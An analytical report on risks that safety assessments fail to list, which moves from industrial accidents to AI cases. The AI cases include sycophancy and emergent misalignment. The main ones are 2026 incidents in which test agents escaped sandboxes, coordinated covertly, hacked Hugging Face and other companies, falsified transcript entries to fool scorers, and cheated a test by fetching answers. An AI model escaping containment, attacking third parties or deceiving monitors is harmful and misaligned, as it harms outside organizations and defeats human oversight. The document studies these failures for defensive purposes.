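Delta did so well because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Most of the unexpected problems had already shown up on Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches.

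These ratios are less precise than they look. The reactor figure compares three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, with the Reactor Safety Study's prediction of one in 20,000. If the prediction had been right, there would still have been about a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents. One of the three was at Chernobyl, a Soviet plant, while the prediction was for American reactors. For the Army systems and hydromechanical devices, the factor of two attributed to better technology is only an assumption.

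The figures also combine risks that nobody knew about with risks that people knew about but underrated. Both Shuttle accidents belong mainly to the second group. Hot gas had leaked past the rocket seals before the Challenger accident, and foam had struck the Shuttle before the Columbia accident. Engineers had seen the damage, and managers had come to accept it. The figures therefore can't show how often a danger was missing from the list.

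The combined figure is still useful for a rule on AI safeguards, because a general-purpose defense can help against both underrated and unknown dangers, and a trace table understates its value in both cases. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system to account for the missing risk. The margin is about equal to the calculated risk if the developers use familiar technology and feel little time pressure. They suggest about four times the calculated risk for new technology developed under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule mattering at least as much as safety, and up to nine times in extreme cases.

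In the worked example, $4,000 a year of listed losses remained after the four targeted controls. With the margin of four, the missing losses would be $16,000. The sandbox would then prevent 30 percent of the $20,000 total, or $6,000, which is more than its $5,000 cost. With a margin of one, it would prevent only $2,400. The sandbox is worth buying if the missing losses are more than about 3.2 times the listed ones, which is well within the range that Benjamin and colleagues found.

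AI companies build new technology in a hurry, so the higher margins seem to suit them better. But the analogy is loose. Most of the data comes from rockets and spacecraft, where a program might fly a few times a year. An AI model has millions of conversations in its first week, so its common faults show up quickly. On the other hand, rockets became safer as engineers fixed each cause of failure, with the risk halving about every 40 flights. An AI company that replaces its model every few months may lose some of its experience each time.

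Benjamin and colleagues also argue that fixing a known risk reduces unknown ones only if the fix is broad. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam. The photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids and space debris. A fix aimed only at foam would not have had that benefit.

### Toulouse and Buncefield

In September 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at a fertilizer factory in Toulouse, France. *Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues, 2013) reports that the explosion killed 30 people and caused €1.5 billion in damage. The worst case in the factory's safety reports was a fire in the ammonium nitrate store.

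The Buncefield depot had a similar gap, because the worst case it had planned for was a large pool of burning fuel. On 11 December 2005, a gauge and a separate high-level switch both failed while a tank was filling, and more than 250,000 liters of gasoline overflowed. The gasoline formed a vapor cloud that exploded, injuring 43 people and causing about £1 billion in damage, but killing no one.

EU rules on major accidents required Buncefield to have a safety report, so this was a failure under a rule that relied on operators to list their dangers. And the missing scenario was not new. Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues (2012), in *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios*, list seven similar accidents before Buncefield:

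- Houston, 1962
- Baytown, Texas, 1977
- Newark, 1983
- Naples, 1985
- Saint-Herblain, France, 1991
- Jacksonville, 1993
- Laem Chabang, Thailand, 1999

Ammonium nitrate, too, had caused many severe explosions, most of them 60 to 90 years before the authors wrote. In Aven's terms, others knew about both dangers but the assessors did not. With a better search, the assessors would have listed both scenarios.

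But the rest of the industry and the authorities hadn't thought an explosion like the one at Buncefield was possible either, so an inspector who checked the operator's report would probably have found nothing wrong with it. That weakens the argument that an experienced reviewer can spot what is missing from a written list.

Even within one company, the people assessing a risk can be unaware of what their colleagues know about it. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association describes an offshore platform where workers noticed a valve "sweating" salty water. The people who assessed the risk concluded that replacing the valve could wait until the next maintenance shutdown. The salt water then corroded the bolts until they broke, and oil and gas escaped. Specialists elsewhere in the company knew this kind of corrosion well, and it had already broken two bolts on the same platform, but the people who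 did the assessment hadn't heard about it.

Paltrinieri and colleagues propose a method that systematically searches past accidents and adds them to the list of hazards. Applied to a depot like Buncefield, it produces the right scenario. They also developed warning signs for this kind of depot, such as how many past events the safety report takes into account, and concluded that these would probably have prevented the accident. This is an easy test to pass because they adapted the method already knowing the causes of the accident, as they partly acknowledge. A stronger test would be to apply the method to 50 depots now and see whether any later accidents match the scenarios it produces.

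Some practitioners think that good lists miss very little. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, has led many thousands of HAZOPs, in which a team goes through a plant and asks what would happen if, say, the flow in a pipe were too high or reversed. It says that when a team does this well, its report includes the accidents that later occur. It also says that scenarios are usually missing because the client didn't want to consider startup, shutdown and maintenance, when 70 to 80 percent of major accidents happen. The consultancy sells these studies and gives no count of accidents to support its claim. Baybutt, another consultant, writes in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (2003) that studies can also miss accidents for reasons other than poor quality.

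Still, the consultancy's explanation agrees with Garrick's. If most unlisted dangers are missing because somebody limited the analysis, regulators should first require better analyses. That would have helped at Toulouse and Buncefield, but not with the fuel assemblies in Texas, where there was no warning before the failure.

### Can anyone predict what a model will be able to do?

Unlike the designers of a fuel depot, who know what it is for, AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared in larger ones. On some arithmetic problems, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted this by extending the results of the smaller models.

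Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a correct answer has five digits and the model gets credit only if all five are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right only 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per digit the score is 33 percent, and at 95 percent it is 77 percent. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score seems to jump. More than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

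This correction was important, but it is less reassuring for safety engineers than it might seem. An attack on a computer either works or doesn't, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. The steady improvement underneath gives warning only if someone is measuring it.

By 2025, researchers were mostly asking when AI performance can be predicted. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed earlier data and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. Overall progress is easier to forecast than any one ability, which is a problem for rules that tie controls to particular dangers.

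The obvious alternative, testing the finished model, has become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release, even when they have listed the danger and tested for it.

### The update that flattered its users

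On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, encouraged angry users and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Before releasing the update, the company ran its standard automated tests, checked for serious safety risks, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had only the testers' unease to weigh against the good results. It released the update, which it later called the wrong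 decision.

The danger was well known. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had shown that leading AI assistants were sycophantic and that people's ratings can encourage it. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models prohibited sycophancy. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened whatever had been keeping the problem in check.

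So a better list would probably have prevented this failure. If the list had included sycophancy, OpenAI would have had to test for it, and a bad score would have been much harder to overrule than a feeling. The company has since added tests for sycophancy.

The case also shows that general-purpose defenses can fail. A sandbox would have been useless, because the harm came through ordinary conversation. The small trial did not help either, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. OpenAI limited the damage because it could return to the old version within days. Rolling back works against almost any fault in an update, as long as somebody notices it. Testers had also noticed something they could not name, which is what anomaly detection should ideally do, but OpenAI gave that kind of evidence too little weight in its release process.

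### Bad code and bad behavior

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

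When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The effect seemed to depend on the assistant harming someone who trusted it. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the question contained a particular phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing.

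This is the best AI example of a danger that almost nobody knew about. Before publication, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the work, says the researchers found the real results highly surprising.

People already knew that extra training can weaken a model's safeguards. But a weakened model usually agrees to harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues found that their model still refused many of them. A developer who had listed "extra training weakens refusals" and tested for it could have missed the problem. The coding company could easily miss it too. If it trained its agent on customers' old code, flaws included, its assessor would think of the table's row "inserts vulnerable code" and rely on code review, and nobody would expect the agent to become hostile in conversation.

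A longer list of risks would not have helped before 2025. Asking the model a wide range of questions after every change in training might have, because the odd answers were not hard to find once somebody asked. This is a kind of general-purpose defense, since testers can look for any strange behavior without a theory of its cause.

No customer was harmed, so this counts as a discovery rather than a serious failure. But it was relevant to real products. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training also began to misbehave more widely. In 12 percent of one set of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating. Within a year of surprising the specialists, this was a danger that a developer ought to list.

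### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that the company would not release it to everyone. It gave selected organizations access so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic said the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, not from training the model specifically to hack.

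Nearly everybody had already listed this danger. Large-scale cyberattacks are one of the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had named cyber operations, including the discovery of unknown flaws, as something to investigate. It had also suggested releasing models with such abilities in stages, which is roughly what the company did.

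The timing surprised people. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Someone who had extended the trend would have expected this level of skill before the end of the year. The model's practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

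Mythos Preview is therefore evidence in favor of naming risks. Anthropic knew to test for dangerous hacking skills, found them before general release, and had a response in mind. The case also shows a limit of controls that target the cause of a danger. A developer that planned to avoid these skills by not teaching them would have failed, because the model acquired them along with everything else it learned. Restricting access worked regardless of how the model had acquired them.

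### Why there is no reliable rate for AI

The natural next step would be to count how many recorded AI incidents involved a danger that the developer hadn't listed. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, contains more than a thousand incidents, mostly from news reports. It records who allegedly built the system, who used it and who was harmed, but not the developer's earlier risk assessment, which for most incidents is private, if it exists.

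Even with both documents, the answer would depend on how broadly the researcher read them. Before each of the three AI events, someone at the company or in the field had written down a term that covers it ("sycophancy", "misalignment" or "cyber operations"). If such a term is enough, none of the three dangers was unlisted, but if the developer must also have had a specific test for the danger, two of them were. Neither reading is absurd, yet the rate of unlisted dangers is zero under the first and 67 percent under the second.

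Aven's classes don't settle this. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association classes the attacks of September 11, 2001 as events that some people knew about and others didn't, but adds that they could equally be classed as events that analysts had considered and dismissed. Ale, Hartford and Slater, in *Dragons, black swans and decisions*, complain that the term "black swan" once meant a complete surprise to everybody and now covers events that surprised only some people. Under the older meaning, Toulouse, Buncefield and the flattering chatbot would not count. Of the cases described here, only the insecure-code experiment and the buckled fuel come close to qualifying.

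Hindsight biases the count in the other direction. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find a warning that somebody should have heeded, but they don't go back to the thousands of days when there were similar warnings and no accident followed. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association looked at three offshore incidents, including a broken hose that spilled about 4,400 cubic meters of oil. Official investigators had found missing or inadequate risk assessments in all three, but the association cautions that this judgment was made in hindsight.

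The choice of cases also matters. Paltrinieri and colleagues studied Toulouse and Buncefield because the safety reports had not covered what happened there. These two accidents show that unlisted dangers can cause serious failures, but estimating how often would also require counting the accidents that safety reports had covered, and fewer papers are written about those. News coverage of AI incidents has a similar bias, since strange failures make better stories than ordinary ones. Some failures also go unreported because nobody recognizes them, which is probably more common for dangers that nobody is looking for.

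Judging from the engineering evidence, I think unlisted and underrated dangers together often account for more of the risk in a young technology than the dangers its analysts have measured. I also think somebody knew about most of those unlisted and underrated dangers. I can only guess how far this applies to AI.

Better data may come from California, where published frameworks and mandatory incident reports will both be available for the first time. But the state's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will combine the incidents and leave out the developers' names. An official with access to the full reports could still make a reliable count. She would have several readers agree on how specific an entry must be to cover an incident, then give them each incident and the framework in force at the time. She would include the incidents that the frameworks covered as well as those they didn't.

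## What did general-purpose defenses do in the AI agent incidents of summer 2026?

Nobody has made such a count yet, but one incident shows how several general-purpose defenses performed in an unexpected failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published the next month, includes a timeline precise enough to check what each layer of protection did.

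The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. Without them, safety depended mainly on the sandbox and on people noticing if it failed. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, took a smaller part.

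### What happened

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a message for others on a shared internal service | OpenAI reports no alert |
| Late May | Some reached the internet against OpenAI's rules | An internal team saw this, and saw an agent using the messages |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's internal research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff investigated and let the test continue |
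| July 4–5 | Overloaded the shared service until it stopped working | An outage alert led staff to signs of a break-in. They rebuilt the service |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. It reports no alert |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's anomaly detection flagged the intrusion. The company disclosed it on July 16 |
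| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had brought in these researchers, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved.

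OpenAI was slow to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

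### A sandbox built for an earlier threat

OpenAI intended the sandbox's network controls to address particular risks, including uncontrolled network activity, connections to prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. These risks are broad, much like the row "acts outside its assigned workspace", and uncontrolled network activity did occur. A trace table would have listed that hazard with a sensible control beside it.

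But naming the hazard didn't determine how strong the control had to be. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness, based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". Many tasks required extra software, so sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied it. This was a reasonable compromise for agents that worked alone and gave up when blocked, but these agents shared what they had learned with each other and rarely gave up.

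On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another way. A test with a simple pass mark, such as blocking 10,000 attempts to reach unapproved addresses, might not have revealed this weakness. A better test would have had a capable model spend days trying to get out of the sandbox, and OpenAI now plans to run similar tests regularly.

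OpenAI had not expected agents in separate tests to cooperate. It trains some models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training led them to look for other agents even when the tool was off. An agent that found a weakness could post it on the shared service for the others, and many sandboxes that looked separate could then fail together from a common cause.

### What staff did with the alerts

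The June 27 alert came from a general security tool that detected scanning on the research network. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so the activity may have looked like the assigned work, only messier than expected.

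Staff responded more strongly to the July 5 alert. They found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. They took the service offline, removed the agents' shared credentials, blocked the weakness, restricted what agents could ask the service to do, and notified the software's maker. Most of these steps addressed the specific route the agents had taken. Agents reached the internet again by another route less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

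The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Yet an internal team had seen such messages in May, and the responders had seen them in June. Information had similarly failed to reach the right people before the leak on the Norwegian offshore platform.

On July 19, an alert about unusual use of credentials led staff to stop the test about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had gained control of a group of research computers and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, the defense that caught the agents. The agents might have been able to disable the tool with those credentials, but OpenAI doesn't report that they used them to interfere with it.

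That alert concerned the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reports no alerts in the 11 days before the alert, which include the whole attack on Hugging Face.

### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Anomaly detection worked better at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its system uses a language model to sort through security records, and it flagged the break-in because several signals fitted together. The company did not know who was attacking it, and when it published the disclosure, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. By then it had closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials.

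This was the clearest success for a general-purpose defense, though it came late. Before Hugging Face cut them off, the agents had run their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place largely over a weekend, so the old arrangement probably delayed its response.

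A targeted control also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face's analysts asked commercial AI models to help them study the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. The analysts switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and did in hours what they say would usually take days.

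### Did the defenses fail, or did the response?

General-purpose defenses arguably failed. Agents escaped the sandbox in May and again in July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm while the agents were attacking another company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

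The opposing view is that the defenses gave enough warning but people didn't use it. Someone at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, all before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets OpenAI's report this way, and OpenAI admits that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

The dates mostly support the second view up to July 7. If staff had stopped ExploitGym on June 27 and kept it stopped until they understood why agents were writing to each other, the runs that attacked Hugging Face would probably not have started when they did. But this view can't explain the next 11 days, because staff had no alert during that time that they could have misjudged.

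Staff quickly found the cause of the June alert, but they didn't treat what they found as an emergency. OpenAI says that agents' behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", which are also a list of named dangers. Anomaly detection can work without a list of hazards, but it can still do no good if the people who receive its alerts act only on events they already recognize.

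### The safeguards that OpenAI left out

OpenAI had other defenses that it didn't use in the test. Its customer products include instructions that tell models to stay within bounds, and its coding agent has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

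OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but they did not cover these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These estimates are probably optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring to find this kind of behavior while reviewing the incident, when it already knew what to look for. An alert a day earlier would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and the staff on call in June had decided not to stop it.

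There was a reason to leave out some of these safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would make a test of hacking ability pointless. But a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning needn't change the test's result. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

Monitors also depend on truthful records. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied contained such falsified entries. The cases they saw were small experiments aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. It isn't clear how this fits with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave to the outside researchers.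 The agents showed little sign of disguising their reasoning, which the newer monitors read.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's main security lesson is that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls to prevent failures, detect them and limit the damage. Its new design has two separate layers of network isolation, so one compromised service shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. An objective such as "code from this test must not reach the internet" covers more than a single cause of harm. A company could trace its controls to such objectives much as it could trace them to unsafe states.

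OpenAI also warns that agents can chain several small flaws and access rights into one attack, and that people who examine each flaw alone may miss the danger. Trace tables and LOPA both encourage separate assessment. A shared service, a shared credential and some tasks that nobody can solve might each look tolerable in separate rows of a trace table, but together they gave agents a reason to look for a way around the test and a place to exchange information. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

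OpenAI also now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts from the reasoning monitors to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to identify the danger first, so the rule can apply to failures nobody foresaw. It will sometimes stop harmless work, and how much depends on how often the alerts are false.

The company is also writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. The list will help if the same thing happens again, but somebody still has to decide what to do about behavior that isn't on it.

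### Anthropic's open door

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the models didn't have to escape from anything, because the test machines had internet access. The models' instructions said there was none, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs such tests, had left the machines connected.

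Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, not through an alarm. The two affected organizations it could initially reach hadn't noticed anything. The earliest of the three dated from April, but Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, that its first review had missed.

In one case, a general-purpose defense run by a third party limited the damage. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and the registry's automated security removed it about an hour later, after 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

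Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. It has since added a monitor that watches for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action and ends the task before it alerts a person, so stopping the agent doesn't depend on staff deciding quickly.

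Anthropic (2026) reports that, in later tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. But a newer type of monitor, which examines the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitor wrongly treated this as true. Monitors that read reasoning are therefore not an independent layer of defense when the model's own account can mislead them.

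### The AI Security Institute, Meta, Google and Moonshot

As with OpenAI's alert of June 27, a general security monitor at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected unusual activity during a hacking test. AISI stopped all the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the harmful activity had begun three days earlier. AISI says that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught it sooner.

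No agent in AISI's sandbox tried to break into the institute's other systems, but the sandbox's open internet connection let agents act against outsiders. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In Aven's terms, this was closest to a danger that the assessor had considered and dismissed. Ordinary caution by other people helped to prevent harm. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment.

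Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner gave a model internet access, and the model then hacked another company. The partner was again Irregular. In a letter about the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's sandboxes and real-time anomaly detection were adequate. Willison (2026) reports that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Three competing developers had relied on the same supplier for containment, a common-cause weakness that each could have missed in its own risk assessment.

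The case involving Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was milder, and Moonshot did not disclose it. Frontier Security, an American company, said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had got around the limits of a test sandbox to look up the answers. *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (每日经济新闻, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says the sandbox still allowed connections to a few websites, one of which had the answers. The model did not attack anyone, and Moonshot declined to comment.

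The testers at Frontier Security had used software from the AI Security Institute, which blamed their configuration. Frontier Security replied that it had kept the default settings, according to *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026). Either way, an inspector who read the word "sandbox" in a risk assessment would have learned little about what this sandbox blocked.

### How far the evidence goes

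These are only a few cases, and most public information about them comes from the organizations whose defenses were in question. Their accounts can also change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The outside review of the OpenAI incident doesn't settle the main questions about defenses. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read date from July 7 or later. The review did not cover how well safeguards worked, so they did not check whether OpenAI's unused monitors would have caught the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact nonpublic information from their report. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6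 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they found mistakes in its work.

The incidents came to light because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often a sandbox holds. They may not include most of the failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

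The incidents also don't show how a traceability rule affects general-purpose defenses. OpenAI doesn't attribute its weak sandbox or missing monitors to any legal requirement. All the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, several with safeguards deliberately reduced. The coding company's agent would normally run with its safeguards on and without instructions to attack anything, so a sandbox should contain it more easily.

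## How reliable are general-purpose defenses against failures nobody foresaw?

Nobody can test a defense directly against a failure nobody has thought of, but the coding company can work out what conditions each of its defenses depends on and how likely those conditions are to hold.

### A sandbox needs openings

A sealed sandbox would protect everyone outside it from any failure, but an agent inside couldn't deliver any work. Bengio and colleagues credit sandboxing with preventing "unexpected harms from unexpected actions", but note that developers can't always use it when a system has to act directly on the world. The coding agent needs at least three openings in its sandbox, and each rests on an assumption about what could go wrong.

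| Opening | Why the agent needs it | What the company assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | To install software libraries | The agent will only download | The registry also accepts uploads, so the agent could publish a customer's code |
| Customer's code repository | To deliver its work | Nothing runs until a person has reviewed it | The customer's servers test new code automatically as soon as it arrives |
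| Copy of the customer's database | To try out its code on realistic data | The copy contains nothing sensitive | Someone forgot to remove names and addresses |

These assumptions are reasonable for a human programmer, and perhaps for last year's agents. They are most likely to fail when an agent does something its designers never considered, which is when the company most needs the sandbox. For instance, OpenAI's agents took over a service that supplied their sandboxes with software.

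Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* distinguishes between a misconfigured test environment and a flaw nobody knew about. Routine tests of blocked addresses can miss an unknown flaw, so the company also needs fewer and narrower openings.

For example, the company could keep its own copies of 500 packages it has checked and let the agent download only from there. The agent could not then publish anything through this opening or install malware under an invented name. But a customer whose project needed another package would have to wait for someone to check it, and the company would have to update its copies whenever a security fix was released for one of them.

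However narrow the openings are, flawed code will still leave the sandbox along with the good code.

### Limits on permissions, tools and budgets

The company can limit an agent's permissions, tools and budget without understanding how the model works. Budgets are the easiest to reason about. If the agent can delete at most 20 files an hour and each session ends after two hours, one session can't delete more than 40 files, even if nobody predicts the failure or notices it in time. This holds as long as the agent can't change the limit.

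But this guarantee covers only what the company counts. One of those 40 files could be the only copy of a customer's accounts, and an email to a stranger uses almost none of the budget. A thousand agents could also delete 40,000 files, so the company needs a combined limit for all its agents as well as one for each session.

Tools are hard to limit because an agent can combine them. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that posts questions on a public forum might each pass a safety review, but together they let the agent publish the records. A command line is even harder to limit because it gives the agent access to every program on the machine.

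Tight limits also block legitimate work. A customer who wants to clear out 5,000 old log files will ask for an exemption, and a busy employee may grant it without much thought. Bengio and colleagues note that people who oversee AI systems tend to trust them more than they should. After enough exemptions, the written limits may be a poor guide to what the agents can do.

### Removing knowledge from the model

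A developer can also limit what the model knows by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by training a finished model to lose a skill, which researchers call unlearning. According to Bengio and colleagues, both can make a model safer. However, filtering a huge dataset is expensive and error-prone, while unlearning removes some good uses of the skill and is hard to do robustly. The developer also has to decide what to remove, so this kind of limit requires much more foresight than a budget does.

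Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, but the model was still much better than its predecessor at exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3. The filtering removed fewer than 10 points of what would have been a 57-point gain.

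The effect may have been modest because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Understanding why a program misbehaves helps a person both repair it and attack it. Bengio and colleagues say that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. Moonshot could probably have lowered the score further by removing more material about how software fails, but customers buy the model largely for its coding. The released version remained very good at coding, scoring 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent.

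This limit was aimed at a named danger. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links it to growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking. The limit might still help in an unforeseen failure, because an agent that is worse at exploiting flaws is less likely to break out of a sandbox, whatever its reason for trying. With a score of 81 percent, though, the benefit is probably small, and the limit would not prevent failures that require no hacking skill, such as an agent emailing a stranger.

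Moonshot still had a good reason to try limiting the model's knowledge. It planned to publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without a sandbox, a budget or a monitor. Moonshot can't recall the weights once they are published. Limits on the model's knowledge are among the few defenses that remain on other people's computers, at least until someone trains the model further.

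### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

Anomaly detection can reveal a failure that passes through a permitted opening and stays within budget, but rare failures are hard to pick out. Suppose the company's customers run a million sessions a month, 10 of which are harmful. A detector that flags 90 percent of harmful sessions and 0.1 percent of harmless ones would raise, on average, 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones each month.

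True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the detector flags only one harmless session in 1,000. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, staff will spend about 250 hours a month to find nine harmful sessions. The company could afford the one or two full-time employees this requires. But an employee who sees more than 100 false alarms for every real one may well dismiss the real one too.

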